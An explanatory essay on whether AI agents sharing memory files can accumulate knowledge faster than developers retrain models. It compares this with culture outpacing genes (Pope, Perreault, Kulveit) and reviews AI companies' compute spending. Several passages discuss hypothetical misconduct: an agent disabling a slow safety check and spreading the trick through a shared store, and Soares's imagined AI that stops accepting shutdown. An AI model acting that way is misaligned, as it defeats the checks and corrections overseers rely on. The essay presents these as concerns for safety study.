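# How fast AI agents accumulate knowledge compared with how often models are retrained and evaluated

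## The question and the terms it needs

Developers change an AI model by training it, and the model people use stays the same until the next training. In the meantime, AI agents (models that run in a loop with tools to carry out multi-step tasks) can still write down what they find, and other agents can read those notes and build on them. Knowledge can therefore grow among agents even when nobody is training a model. Does it matter how long the time between trainings is?

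Writers on AI risk ask this question because humans learned to farm, sail oceans and build reactors while their genes hardly changed, so natural selection had little influence on what they did next. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that AI would reach a similar point. Its abilities would spread quickly to new fields, but its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend, would not. He called this the "sharp left turn", and much of the later debate has been about whether human evolution is any guide to AI.

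With agents, the more specific worry is that they may learn a great deal between trainings, which are the developer's chance to reward or correct behaviour. A developer who tested a model in March still has a fair idea in June of what its copies can do if they have learned little since, but if they have learned a great deal, they are using methods that nobody had seen in March. Accumulation here means that later agents build on what earlier agents found, until the group can do what no agent could do from scratch, so notes that no agent uses do not count.

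### From raw data to a released model

Models like those behind today's chatbots are networks of simple processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

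Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards some and penalises others. These rewards and penalties, called training feedback, may be based on people's judgments of which answer they prefer, or on an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model behave as its developer intends. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, then add components such as a chat interface and content filters, and release the product.

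The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two kinds of update together, further fine-tuning of the model and new access to databases of recent facts. The question about agents requires separating them, because only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. "Retraining" here means any change a developer makes to the weights, from a small update to training a new model from scratch.

In between, the weights stay fixed. A user who praises a chatbot for a good answer has no effect on them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in a publication that covers AI, points out. There is a benefit in this, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist just by talking to it. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, the product has stored facts in a separate database and the model looks them up, much as it would open an attached file. (Continual learning, in which a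 model would change its own weights from experience while in use, would blur the line between training and use.)

### How agents leave knowledge for one another

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. To fix a bug in a program, for example, it can search the code, make a change, run the tests, read the error and try again, with little help from a person. The software that connects the model to its tools is called "scaffolding". The session doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the agent worked out is lost when the session ends unless it left a record.

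People solved the same problem long ago by writing things up for strangers. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug. The engineer benefits from fixing it, but posting the solution on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, mostly helps others later, so each contributor has little to gain from posting. A company that runs a thousand agents on one body of code gets the benefit of every note itself, so it has a stronger reason to make its agents write things up than any single engineer has to post a solution.

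Companies now sell memory systems for AI agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store of files that agents built on the company's Claude models can read and write. Several agents can work in one store at once without overwriting each other, and a customer can make one store read-only for the whole organisation while leaving others open to changes. The Japanese company Rakuten reports on the same page that its agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors with this memory. This figure comes from a customer and appears on the seller's page, which does not describe the comparison behind it. The mechanism is clear enough, though: agents avoid a mistake because they read a warning about it in a file, without any change to the model's weights.

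A shared store can hold procedures and working code as well as facts. In Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, a "skill" is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts that an agent can run. Because a model can take in only so much text at a time, the agent reads a skill in stages. It sees a description of about 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), reads the main file of about 500 tokens if the skill looks relevant, and opens longer reference documents only when it needs them. This allows an agent to have hundreds of skills available. Anthropic's staff had noticed Claude repeatedly writing the same styling script. Once such a script is saved in a file, later agents can run it.

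*Agent memory*, from AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, separates instructions that people write for agents from notes that agents write for themselves. This matters because if a store mixes the two, a guess that one agent made during a task can carry the same authority as a rule that the project's maintainers approved. People can open and correct these files, but not a model's weights.

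In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents only minimal prompts, a way to send messages, and a shared text store whose contents decayed unless the agents maintained them. No agent had any context beyond its current turn, yet the groups cooperated, found ways to manage the storage, and produced texts that kept evolving. Continuity can therefore lie wholly outside the individual agent, although evolving texts do not by themselves amount to growing ability.

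Closing that distance depends on selecting what to keep. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), an essay reviewing the debate, Steven Byrnes names three ingredients shared by biological evolution and science: something generates variations, something selects those that work, and new variations build on the survivors without any fixed end. He thought the public models of the time lacked the full set because they had no equivalent of the scientific community's habit of leaving refuted ideas out of the next textbook. A store that agents can edit gives them something like a textbook, but it is harder to ensure that they delete the right material. Without good selection, a larger store may not contain more knowledge.

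### Genes, culture and the comparison with AI

Natural selection carries information from one generation to the next through genes. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes this process in an ordinary animal species. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die. Because some left more offspring than others, the mix of inherited traits shifts slightly with each generation. Humans also teach part of what they know to the young, who start from there. Pope estimates, on deliberately cautious assumptions, that this second channel, culture, moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. A reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of Pope's history misleading, particularly the account of animals for whom genes are the only channel.

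In the analogy with AI, training corresponds to selection, which is slow and happens outside the individual, and the weights correspond to genes. An agent's session is a short life, and the shared store is the culture that outlasts it. If the analogy holds, the store could outpace training as culture outpaced genes. Pope rejects the analogy, but he was answering a different argument, in which training might produce something inside a model that then gains abilities faster than training could add them. In the argument about agent populations, the faster process runs outside the model, in files that anyone with access can read, so an objection to one argument does not necessarily apply to the other.

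### What Soares claimed

One of the two parts of Soares's prediction is about abilities. He expects that some team will eventually have an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to a level at which it could threaten the whole world more or less alone. It would probably need no specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the moon without first being selected over many generations for skill at rocket engineering. He has in mind the general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, rather than an AI that rewrites itself into a better one, though he says that could happen too.

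On alignment, he argues that the good behaviour developers saw beforehand will turn out to be shallow. His example is again evolution. Selection for apes that left descendants produced hunger and a liking for sex, because apes could not reason about reproductive success. When humans became able to reason about it, they did not adopt it as their goal, but invented condoms and went on enjoying good food.

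Soares argues that capabilities generalise better than alignment. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because the same logic underlies them all. He pictures these lessons as a well into which any sufficiently capable system slides. They don't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and no comparable force pulls its aims towards those of its developers. New ability also works against earlier alignment training, since a system with almost any aim does better if it stays switched on. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that has trained its AI to accept shutdown and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. After the turn, the AI keeps the accurate thinking it learned in training but no longer accepts shutdown.

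Soares says he is summarising a position more than arguing for it. He grants that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee trouble and adjust their training. He considers a model's good answers to moral questions little evidence against his view. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without any such turn, but he cannot specify those thresholds in advance. He concedes that this makes the claim hard to test and calls that inconvenient. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later forum post in his defence, says readers think he is reporting a trend in which abilities have so far generalised better than alignment, when he is describing a mechanism that would break alignment. On that reading, neither a good nor a bad record to date would settle whether he is right.

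The argument does not depend on shared stores or on how often developers retrain. Soares mentions the idea that culture set humans apart, but only as something his critics say, and he declines to pursue it. Accumulation among agents would be one way for abilities to spread fast, so it bears on the first half of his prediction but not the second. Pope separates the two. He thinks very fast progress is possible, for instance once AI systems contribute heavily to AI research, and he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through it.

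### Growth, delay and the right correction

Arguments about agents and retraining often fail to distinguish how fast knowledge grows, how soon training responds to it, and whether the response is the right one. For example, an agent working on a company's software might find that it finishes sooner if it switches off a slow safety check, and record the trick in a store that 500 other agents read. If the trick is common practice by evening, the agents' shared knowledge has grown within a day.

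Suppose the developer's next retrained model reaches users six weeks later. The update interval is the time between one such release and the next. The trick belongs to the backlog until a round of training or evaluation that could have responded to it has taken place. A further delay, the lag, runs from the day the developer closes the model's training data to the end of the model's evaluation. If an agent finds the trick just after the data closes, that round of training can't include it, even if the new model comes out soon.

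Training might leave the habit unchanged because the developer never saw the note, penalise it because the developer did, or reinforce it by rewarding agents for finishing quickly. A shorter update interval helps only if the training penalises the habit. Soares's argument is almost entirely about whether the correction is right, and daily retraining would do little to reassure him if each day's training shaped only surface behaviour.

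Delay still matters, and Byrnes illustrates this with a fable. A designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them sensible drives, tests them in the Africa of that time and leaves. She returns in 2025 and is surprised to find video games, ice cream and birth control. Much of her surprise comes from having been away so long, and Byrnes accepts that developers who watch their systems as they run are in a very different position. But he doubts that people can keep up once AI systems generate, select and build on ideas by themselves, and he is mostly pessimistic.

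Growth is often harmless, as with a thousand notes on formatting spreadsheets. It becomes an alignment concern when ways of behaving spread. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that models with lasting memory will gather new beliefs and habits, so their alignment in practice may change after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that copies could pass goals and values to each other through a common memory, and gives as an early example several Claude agents that share one file of instructions while working on the same task. Tests before release would then reveal less. A developer might build an artificial memory as large as the real one, but could hardly imitate months of causally connected events. The essay describes readable text as much less worrying than changes that nobody can inspect.

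Retraining also changes only the model's weights, not the files in which agents record what they learn. AAIF counts it as an advantage of files that they need not depend on any one model provider. For the same reason, a trick that agents recorded under last spring's model is still there for this autumn's model to read. Deleting the note requires no training and may take only minutes. Anthropic logs which agent and session produced each memory and lets customers go back to an earlier version, so deletion is easy. But someone still has to notice, among everything else the agents wrote that day, that the note should be deleted.

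## How far human culture outran genetic selection

Genetic selection could not remove a human custom directly, the way a person can delete a file. It could work against a custom only if the people who followed it left fewer children, and then only one generation at a time. Pope estimates that culture moved 100,000 times faster. Researchers who measured the gap using arrowheads, pop songs and finches' beaks got figures thousands of times smaller, mostly because they and Pope counted different things.

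### Pope's calculation

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, each a small adjustment to what it has learned. He also assumes that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, so one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Most of that learning is lost when the person dies. Pope assumes that one part in 10,000 enters lasting culture, which leaves a little over 120,000 updates for each one made by natural selection, and he rounds this down to 100,000.

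Written out, the calculation has four factors:

ratio = (brain updates per second) × (seconds in a generation) × (share that culture keeps) × (worth of one brain update, counted in generations of selection)

Pope in effect sets the last factor to 1. He adds that the true value is probably higher, because he thinks the brain is a better learner than selection is. The ratio moves a long way when the inputs change:

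| Change to Pope's assumptions | Culture's speed relative to selection |
|---|---|
| None | about 126,000 |
| The brain learns only during 16 waking hours a day | about 84,000 |
| A generation lasts 30 years | about 190,000 |
| Culture keeps one part in a million | about 1,260 |
| One generation of selection is worth 1,000 brain updates | about 126 |
| Both of the last two changes | about 1.3 |

The estimate depends heavily on the share that culture keeps, and hardly at all on sleep or the length of a generation. Pope's value for that share is a guess he meant to be cautious, but it may not be, because the share should count only additions to the stock of knowledge, and most learning adds nothing to it. When a child learns from her mother how to tie a shoelace, for example, humanity knows no more about shoelaces. Much other learning is private, such as where someone left the keys.

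Pope's calculation also errs in the other direction, because it counts one brain, while a population has thousands of them learning at the same time. If 10,000 people each learned something different, the ratio would be 10,000 times larger. People mostly learn the same things as their neighbours, so the right multiplier is somewhere between 1 and 10,000, but we can't work out where from this calculation.

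The comparison depends most on the assumption that one brain update and one generation of selection count equally. A brain update may only help someone remember a face until the evening, while a generation of selection tests every member of the species and makes thousands of gene variants slightly more or less common at once. No accepted method converts one into the other. If a generation of selection were worth 126,000 brain updates, culture would have no lead.

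Pope has also used a much larger figure than 100,000. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critique by Zvi Mowshowitz, he describes culture as suddenly releasing about nine orders of magnitude (a factor of a billion) more usable learning. That matches his figure of 1.2 billion updates before he discounts for what is lost when each person dies. The 100,000 is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement. His argument depends only on a very large imbalance between what brains learned and what selection could store, because he argues that AI training has no such imbalance.

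### How long a useful gene takes to spread

Population genetics allows a comparison in better-defined units, the time one improvement takes to reach everybody. Suppose each copy of a gene variant raises its bearer's expected number of children by a fraction *s*. If the variant makes up a share *p* of all copies of the gene, its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are multiplied by about 1 + *s* each generation, so their logarithm rises by about *s*.

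In a population of *N* people, each of whom carries two copies of the gene, a new variant starts as one copy among 2*N*. It has effectively taken over when only about one copy in 2*N* is still the old kind. The odds must therefore climb from 1/(2*N*) to 2*N*, a rise of 2 ln(2*N*) in the logarithm. Dividing by *s* gives the number of generations:

*t* ≈ (2/*s*) ln(2*N*)

A gene variant with an advantage of 1% (*s* = 0.01) takes about 2,000 generations to spread through a population of 10,000 people, or 50,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With an advantage of 5%, which is very strong by the standards of natural selection, it takes about 400 generations, or 10,000 years. Population size makes little difference because the time grows only with its logarithm. In a population 100 times larger, the variant takes about 50% longer to spread.

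A new variant with a 1% advantage is still rare after 12,500 years, making up fewer than 1 in 100 copies of the gene. The formula also applies only to variants that survive their first generations, when a few carriers having no children can eliminate them. A variant with advantage *s* has a chance of roughly 2*s* of surviving this period, so at 1% about 49 out of 50 disappear despite being useful.

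If somebody in the same population finds a better way to fix a stone point to a spear, and everyone copies it within 25 years, culture is 400 to 2,000 times faster than selection on this measure. To reach Pope's 100,000, the new method would have to spread to everyone in six months (against the 1% variant) or about five weeks (against the 5% variant). A craft that takes years to learn can't spread that fast, though a rumour can. This comparison covers one improvement at a time, but both processes carry many at once, so it doesn't show how much each adds in total.

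The formula also assumes that conditions stay constant. If people drop a custom after a century, selection has had only four generations to respond. In that time, the odds of a variant with a 5% advantage rise by about a fifth, so a rare variant is still rare.

### Milk, where genes followed

Some customs last long enough for genetic selection to respond to them. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, after weaning, and most humans once did too. By about 9,000 years ago, people in parts of the Near East and south-eastern Europe were milking their animals. They could make the milk easier to digest by turning it into yoghurt or cheese, which contain less of the sugar, and anyone could learn the method by watching a neighbour.

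The genetic solution was a variant that keeps adults producing lactase. Roughly a third of the world's adults can digest fresh milk, including most people in northern Europe. Some herding peoples in East Africa and Arabia have the same ability through different mutations. In this process, which biologists call gene-culture coevolution, a custom changes which genes are useful, and the genes that spread make the custom more rewarding.

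The formula gives a rough estimate of how strong selection must have been. Over nine thousand years, or 360 generations, a variant that started as one copy in 20,000 would reach about 0.2% of copies with a 1% advantage, about 70% with a 3% advantage, and almost 100% with a 5% advantage. This simplifies the real history, because one copy is enough to digest milk and the benefit probably varied with famine and disease. But an advantage of around 1% could not have made the variant common in that time unless it was already fairly common when milking began.

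Selection responded to milk-drinking because the custom lasted for hundreds of generations and the ability to digest milk affected survival. Few customs meet both conditions. In the thousands of years that the genetic variant for digesting milk took to spread, people also invented writing, smelted iron and built cities. The variant also did nothing to limit the custom, since it helped people digest milk.

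### Arrowheads and animal bodies

These calculations start from assumptions about learning or advantage, whereas *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) used measurements of archaeological remains. Perreault noted that nobody had systematically tested the belief that culture evolves faster than biology. From the archaeological literature, he collected 573 rates of change in features such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

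His unit, the darwin, measures proportional change:

rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If the walls of a region's pots thicken from 5 to 5.5 millimetres over a century, the rate is about 950 darwins.

Measured rates of change fall as the period of measurement grows. A bird's beak may deepen in dry years and shrink again in wet ones, so it changes quickly from year to year but hardly at all over a few decades. Sizes also have practical limits, such as how thick a pot can be. Perreault therefore fitted one line to the rates for objects and another to the rates for animals, and compared the lines at the same interval. Comparing the raw averages, about 4,700 darwins for objects and 3,200 for animals, would be misleading.

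Over one year, the typical object changes by about 2.2% and the typical animal trait by about 1.5%, so culture changes 1.5 times as fast. Over 1,000 years, the changes are about 42% and 6%, and culture's rate is 5.7 times as high. The gap widens because animal traits reverse direction or stall more than objects do. Even when the fitted lines are extended to a million years, the rates differ by a factor of only about 22.

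Many of the animals in the comparison breed every year or more often, which makes biological evolution look faster than it would be in humans. Perreault ran a second analysis, without fossils, that measured change per generation and set a human generation at 20 years. His coefficients imply that culture then changes about 35 times faster than biology over a one-year interval and about 42 times faster over 1,000 years. These figures are rough, since some of the standard errors printed with that analysis don't fit the significance levels beside them, but the direction is clear. This is the comparison that matters for humans, who can't adapt genetically as fast as animals that breed quickly.

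Perreault also thinks his data understate fast cultural change. When the pottery at a site changes abruptly, an archaeologist often can't tell whether the residents adopted a new style or newcomers replaced them. He used only sequences from places where the same population seemed to have stayed, so he may have excluded some fast changes because they looked like replacements. But he also gives reasons to expect that some traditions really do change slowly. Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and groups often punish people who depart from their norms.

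### Pop songs, cars and moths

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues at Imperial College London reported that modern culture changes at about the same pace as wild animals do. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked traits in 17,094 songs from the US charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles in the *British Medical Journal*. The traits included loud guitars, engine power, and topics such as the English aristocracy. The animals used for comparison included Darwin's finches, a snail and the scarlet tiger moth.

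They used a different unit, the haldane, which accounts for the variation within a population, according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. One haldane is a shift in the average of one standard deviation per generation. The choice of unit affects what counts as fast. If the charts in any one year range from ballads to heavy metal, the average song has to change a lot before the shift is large relative to that variety.

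Leroi attributes the slow pace to audiences, who like what they know with a little novelty, and to producers, who supply it. Guitar rock, for example, falls out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later and comes back. The average moves very little over fifty years despite large changes from year to year.

This seems to contradict Perreault, but much of the difference comes from the choice of animals. Biologists had studied them in the hope of seeing evolution within a few decades, and the Imperial team says they evolve at close to the upper limit for organisms. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the animals have generations of about a year, and that the useful comparison is with a species that lives as long as we do. Leroi agrees that even the slowest of his cultural objects evolves faster than human biology. He defends the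 comparison by arguing that a pop song also has a "generation" of about a year, the time it takes for someone to hear it, write something similar and release it.

Together, those two points bring the studies' estimates fairly close. If culture changes as fast as an animal that breeds once a year, and human genes change as much per generation as that animal's do, then culture changes 20 to 25 times as fast as human genes. Perreault's own data imply 35 to 42 times, and both estimates are far below 100,000.

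### Why the measurements fall so far short of Pope

Pope counts all the learning that takes place, while Perreault and the Imperial team count the net cultural change left after reversals cancel out. For example, musicians and listeners learn a lot in every revival of guitar rock, but the fifty-year average stays about where it was.

The measurements also miss most of what people mean by progress. Replacing stone arrowheads with iron ones of the same length counts as zero change in length, while doubling the thickness of a pot counts as a large change whether or not the pot is better. The studies sampled several of the steadier parts of culture. The Imperial team had no suitable data on computers or phones, which Leroi expects would have shown very fast change.

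Counting kinds of tools gives a different result from measuring their size. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a study of why culture changes in bursts, notes that the number of cultural traits can grow exponentially. The archaeological record also contains long quiet periods, short explosions and severe losses. If the number of techniques doubles at regular intervals while genetic change stays roughly steady, no single ratio describes how much faster culture changes, because the ratio would be far higher for the last century than for the Stone Age.

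Some of that apparent acceleration may be an artefact of measurement. Perreault points out that archaeologists usually have to measure older objects over longer intervals, which lowers the rates they find. In his data, an object ten times as old shows a rate about 44% lower. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) questions whether rates should be measured in calendar years at all, since a year with billions of people alive contains many more chances to invent and copy than a year in the Neolithic. If time were measured by the number of those chances, the modern pace would look much slower, though according to the paper the conversion would be very hard.

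The well-recorded history of the game of go shows how much the pace of cultural change can vary. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measured how far the popularity of opening moves shifted each year since 1945. The shifts grew steadily after the internet arrived, peaked briefly after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a leading professional in 2016, and then became smaller again. Genetic change in the players did not cause these variations, and a single rate of cultural change would not have predicted them.

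We can be confident that culture changes faster than human genes, but not about how much more usable knowledge it adds per generation. Perreault's ratio of 35 to 42 is probably much too low as an estimate of added knowledge because it comes from the sizes of objects, and Pope's 100,000 depends on a conversion rate that nobody has measured.

### Why other animals did not take off

Pope's estimate accompanies a history in which what each animal learned was lost until humans began to pass some of it on. Jan Kulveit calls this history misleading in a reply, arguing that animals have always passed more than genes to their young. Parents teach by example, mothers pass on microbes, hormones and the conditions of the womb, and beavers leave dams to their offspring.

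Kulveit argues that passing things on is so useful that ways of doing it keep evolving, and that it would be odd if such an enormous gain had gone unused for hundreds of millions of years. His main evidence is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, and he thinks they are the mechanism for copying behaviour in bulk. If monkeys have had that mechanism all along, the lack of it can't be what held them back. This evidence is weaker than he makes it sound, because neuroscientists still dispute what mirror neurons are for, and macaques, in which researchers first found them, imitate rather little.

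Pope replied that all these channels are roughly saturated. They give each generation a fixed head start, which never grows. Suppose selection adds *g* units of useful information per generation, and parental teaching is worth a constant *c*. After *t* generations the species has

*gt* + *c*

and its rate of progress is still *g*, exactly as if nobody taught anything. If each generation can instead add a further *k* to what it inherited, the total becomes

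(*g* + *k*)*t*

and *k* can be far larger than *g*, because brains learn so much faster than selection works. Teaching a young chimpanzee to crack nuts raises the line, but it does not make the line steeper unless the young chimpanzee goes on to improve the method and pass that on.

The pattern Pope describes is broadly real. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that proposed cases of cumulative culture in animals, such as tool use in chimpanzees and navigation in birds, typically lack the sustained growth in complexity seen in human culture, though researchers still debate them. Kulveit accepts that humans crossed some threshold that other species have not, but he denies that this is because other species already pass on as much as they can. In his view, animals could pass on more than they do, perhaps even more than they can learn, but don't because the benefit would be too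 small to justify it.

He thinks the missing piece was more like new software than extra bandwidth. Attaching a modem to each end of an old telephone line let the same wire carry far more information, and symbolic language could have done something similar for channels that apes already had. He imagines a human ancestor who gains a spell worth a 50% fitness advantage by repeating the right 128 bits. The ancestor's brain can easily carry 128 bits but has to stumble on the right ones, so progress of that kind would come suddenly.

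Pope answered that he never set out to explain why humans in particular were the exception. He says unused learning was a necessary condition for the explosion, and that other conditions may have been necessary too. Kulveit responds that this makes the claim safer but less informative. If the whole explanation is "a large unused resource, plus other things", it fits almost any history, and it is hard to say what it implies for other cases. Kulveit's objection seems right, because Pope's original version made a definite claim about where the unused resource was, and the later version keeps the conclusion while dropping some of its support.

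Cultures can also lose knowledge, though larger and better-connected populations lose less and invent more. The encyclopedia cites Tasmania, where researchers think that demographic changes led people to lose complex tools their ancestors had made. These were modern humans with full language, so neither limited communication nor a lack of symbols can explain the loss.

A simple calculation shows how forgetting could produce both the plateau and the take-off. Suppose a group invents 2 techniques from scratch each generation and forgets 10% of those it has. Its stock settles at 20, where gains and losses balance, even if its members could teach many more. If existing techniques also help people find new ones, and every 100 lead to 5 more per generation, the stock settles at 40. At 9 more per 100, it settles at 200. At 11, gains exceed losses at every size and the stock grows without limit.

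In this picture, a species can stay on a plateau for a very long time with spare capacity in every channel, and a small change in language, group size or memory can then start growth. This supports Kulveit's doubt that saturation explains the plateau, and it is consistent with Pope's point that what people learned could only accumulate once enough of it outlived them. It also implies that growth can begin without a billionfold store of wasted learning. The size of that store would affect how fast culture grew after the threshold, but would be little help in judging how close any other population of learners is to crossing it.

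## Whether AI training has the same built-in imbalance

If a huge store of wasted learning sped up human culture, it matters whether AI development wastes learning too. Pope thinks it doesn't, and his case against treating evolution as a warning depends on that. His argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection gave each human brain about a billion steps of learning for every step it took itself, and almost all of that learning vanished at death.
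2. Humans leapt ahead when culture began to save some of it.
3. AI developers don't divide their resources this way, and a model keeps what training taught it.
4. AI systems that share knowledge therefore have no comparable store to release, so the human leap is no guide to how AI will develop.

In support of the third step, Pope points to how developers spend their computing. For a given budget, the best way they know to gain ability is to train one large model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. They do start each new model from scratch, which looks wasteful, but he says each leading model uses several times more computing than the last. If each uses *r* times as much as the one before, then all the earlier models together used

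1/*r* + 1/*r*² + 1/*r*³ + … = 1/(*r* − 1)

of what the newest one uses. When *r* is 4 this comes to a third, so even perfect recycling of every earlier model would add only a third to the computing behind the new one. Human generations, by contrast, each learned about as much as the one before, so 100 of them together learned 100 times as much as the next.

But models don't always grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, though probably more when experiments are included. Recycling helps more when models stay the same size, but five equal models together would still hold only five times the computing of one.

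### What a repeat of the human case would take

According to Pope, to repeat the human case a developer would have to deliberately build, inside the AI, a learning process whose goals leave out human values, give it billions of times more power to learn and search than the training around it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

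He adds that nested learning isn't worth the computing it takes. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known method, used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Other researchers later removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope's conditions are much stricter than the danger requires. He argues that a learning process that arises by accident is as real as a planned one, and that it only needs to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, which may take far less than a billionfold advantage. Supervision can also be present and still fail. He points out that natural selection never stopped acting as a check on culture. Monastic communities, for example, have few children, which limits their size. But he thinks selection restrained such customs better when culture changed slowly, and that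 it has become less effective as culture has sped up.

A shared store of agents' notes only partly meets Pope's conditions. Companies build such stores on purpose, and a folder of notes has no goals of its own. People can also read the notes. If Mowshowitz is right, though, the developer's supervision could become inadequate simply because the notes change faster than anyone checks them.

### The two fast routes Pope allows

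Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and he expects progress to speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. An AI could also gather training data that makes it more capable, for instance by running biological experiments and analysing the results much faster than human scientists do.

He considers the data route the riskier of the two. He argues that changing a model's architecture has little effect on its values, whereas models get many of their values from their data, so an AI that keeps refining its own data could drift away from human values. But he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than everything before it. He also thinks developers can study both routes by experimenting on current systems.

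Agents that read one another's notes are close to the data route, except that what they gather goes into files and may never pass through training. This makes Pope's optimism about that route harder to apply to them. He calls the risk manageable partly because he thinks training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. That claim is about how training changes weights, and a note in a file works by a different mechanism.

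Mowshowitz replies that both routes repeat what human culture did. AI systems that improve AI research resemble people working out how to teach other people, and AI systems that seek out data resemble people writing books for their children. He asks why an AI with the ability of a human researcher, running at machine speed in many copies, wouldn't speed up research by orders of magnitude. The speedup would be smaller if the copies spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. He would count a transformation within a few years as sharp, even if each month looked much like the last, because agriculture took millennia to transform human life and industry took centuries.

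### How companies divide their computing

Pope's claim about resources is now easier to check, because AI companies have begun to publish accounts. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the 2026 spending and free users for at most another 7%. The rest, at least 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models.

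Epoch AI has compiled figures for Anthropic and for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they are based on press reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training.

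| Company and period | Training and research | Running models for users | Spending on users per dollar of training and research | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at most $0.95 | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.66 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at most $0.51 | Tom's Hardware |
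| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $0.27 | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $0.05 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, forecast through 2030 | about $440 billion | about $225 billion | $0.51 | The Decoder |

In every row the company spends less on running models for users than on developing them. Leaked accounts suggest the same was true of OpenAI in 2025. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports $7.5 billion in costs of revenue, probably mostly for running models. Research and development cost $19.18 billion. That total covers more than computing, but $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, a major supplier of OpenAI's computing.

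The balance could still shift towards use. Anthropic's customers used so little computing partly because the company could not supply as much as they wanted.

"Training and research" also covers a lot of work besides making the models that people use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs that produced released models used 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models write) and models that the companies never released.

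Pope doubted that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research computing outside final runs as on the runs themselves. The comparison isn't exact, because Pope was considering the tuning of one model. Denain and Wu also caution that experiments use chips less efficiently, so the difference in computing is smaller than the ninefold difference in spending. Still, trial models resemble the short lives in Pope's account of evolution, because researchers train a small model, measure it, and discard it, keeping only the conclusion. If they could save everything those models learned, they would have perhaps ten times as much as from the final runs alone, which is a substantial gain but far less than a billionfold one.

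Anthropic's accounts allow a rough upper limit on the ratio of use to training. If final training runs took a tenth of its training and research spending, as they did at OpenAI, they would have cost about $0.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and running models for users would have cost at most five times that. Counting all of Anthropic's other computing spending as use, including its experiments, raises the ratio to only about 14.

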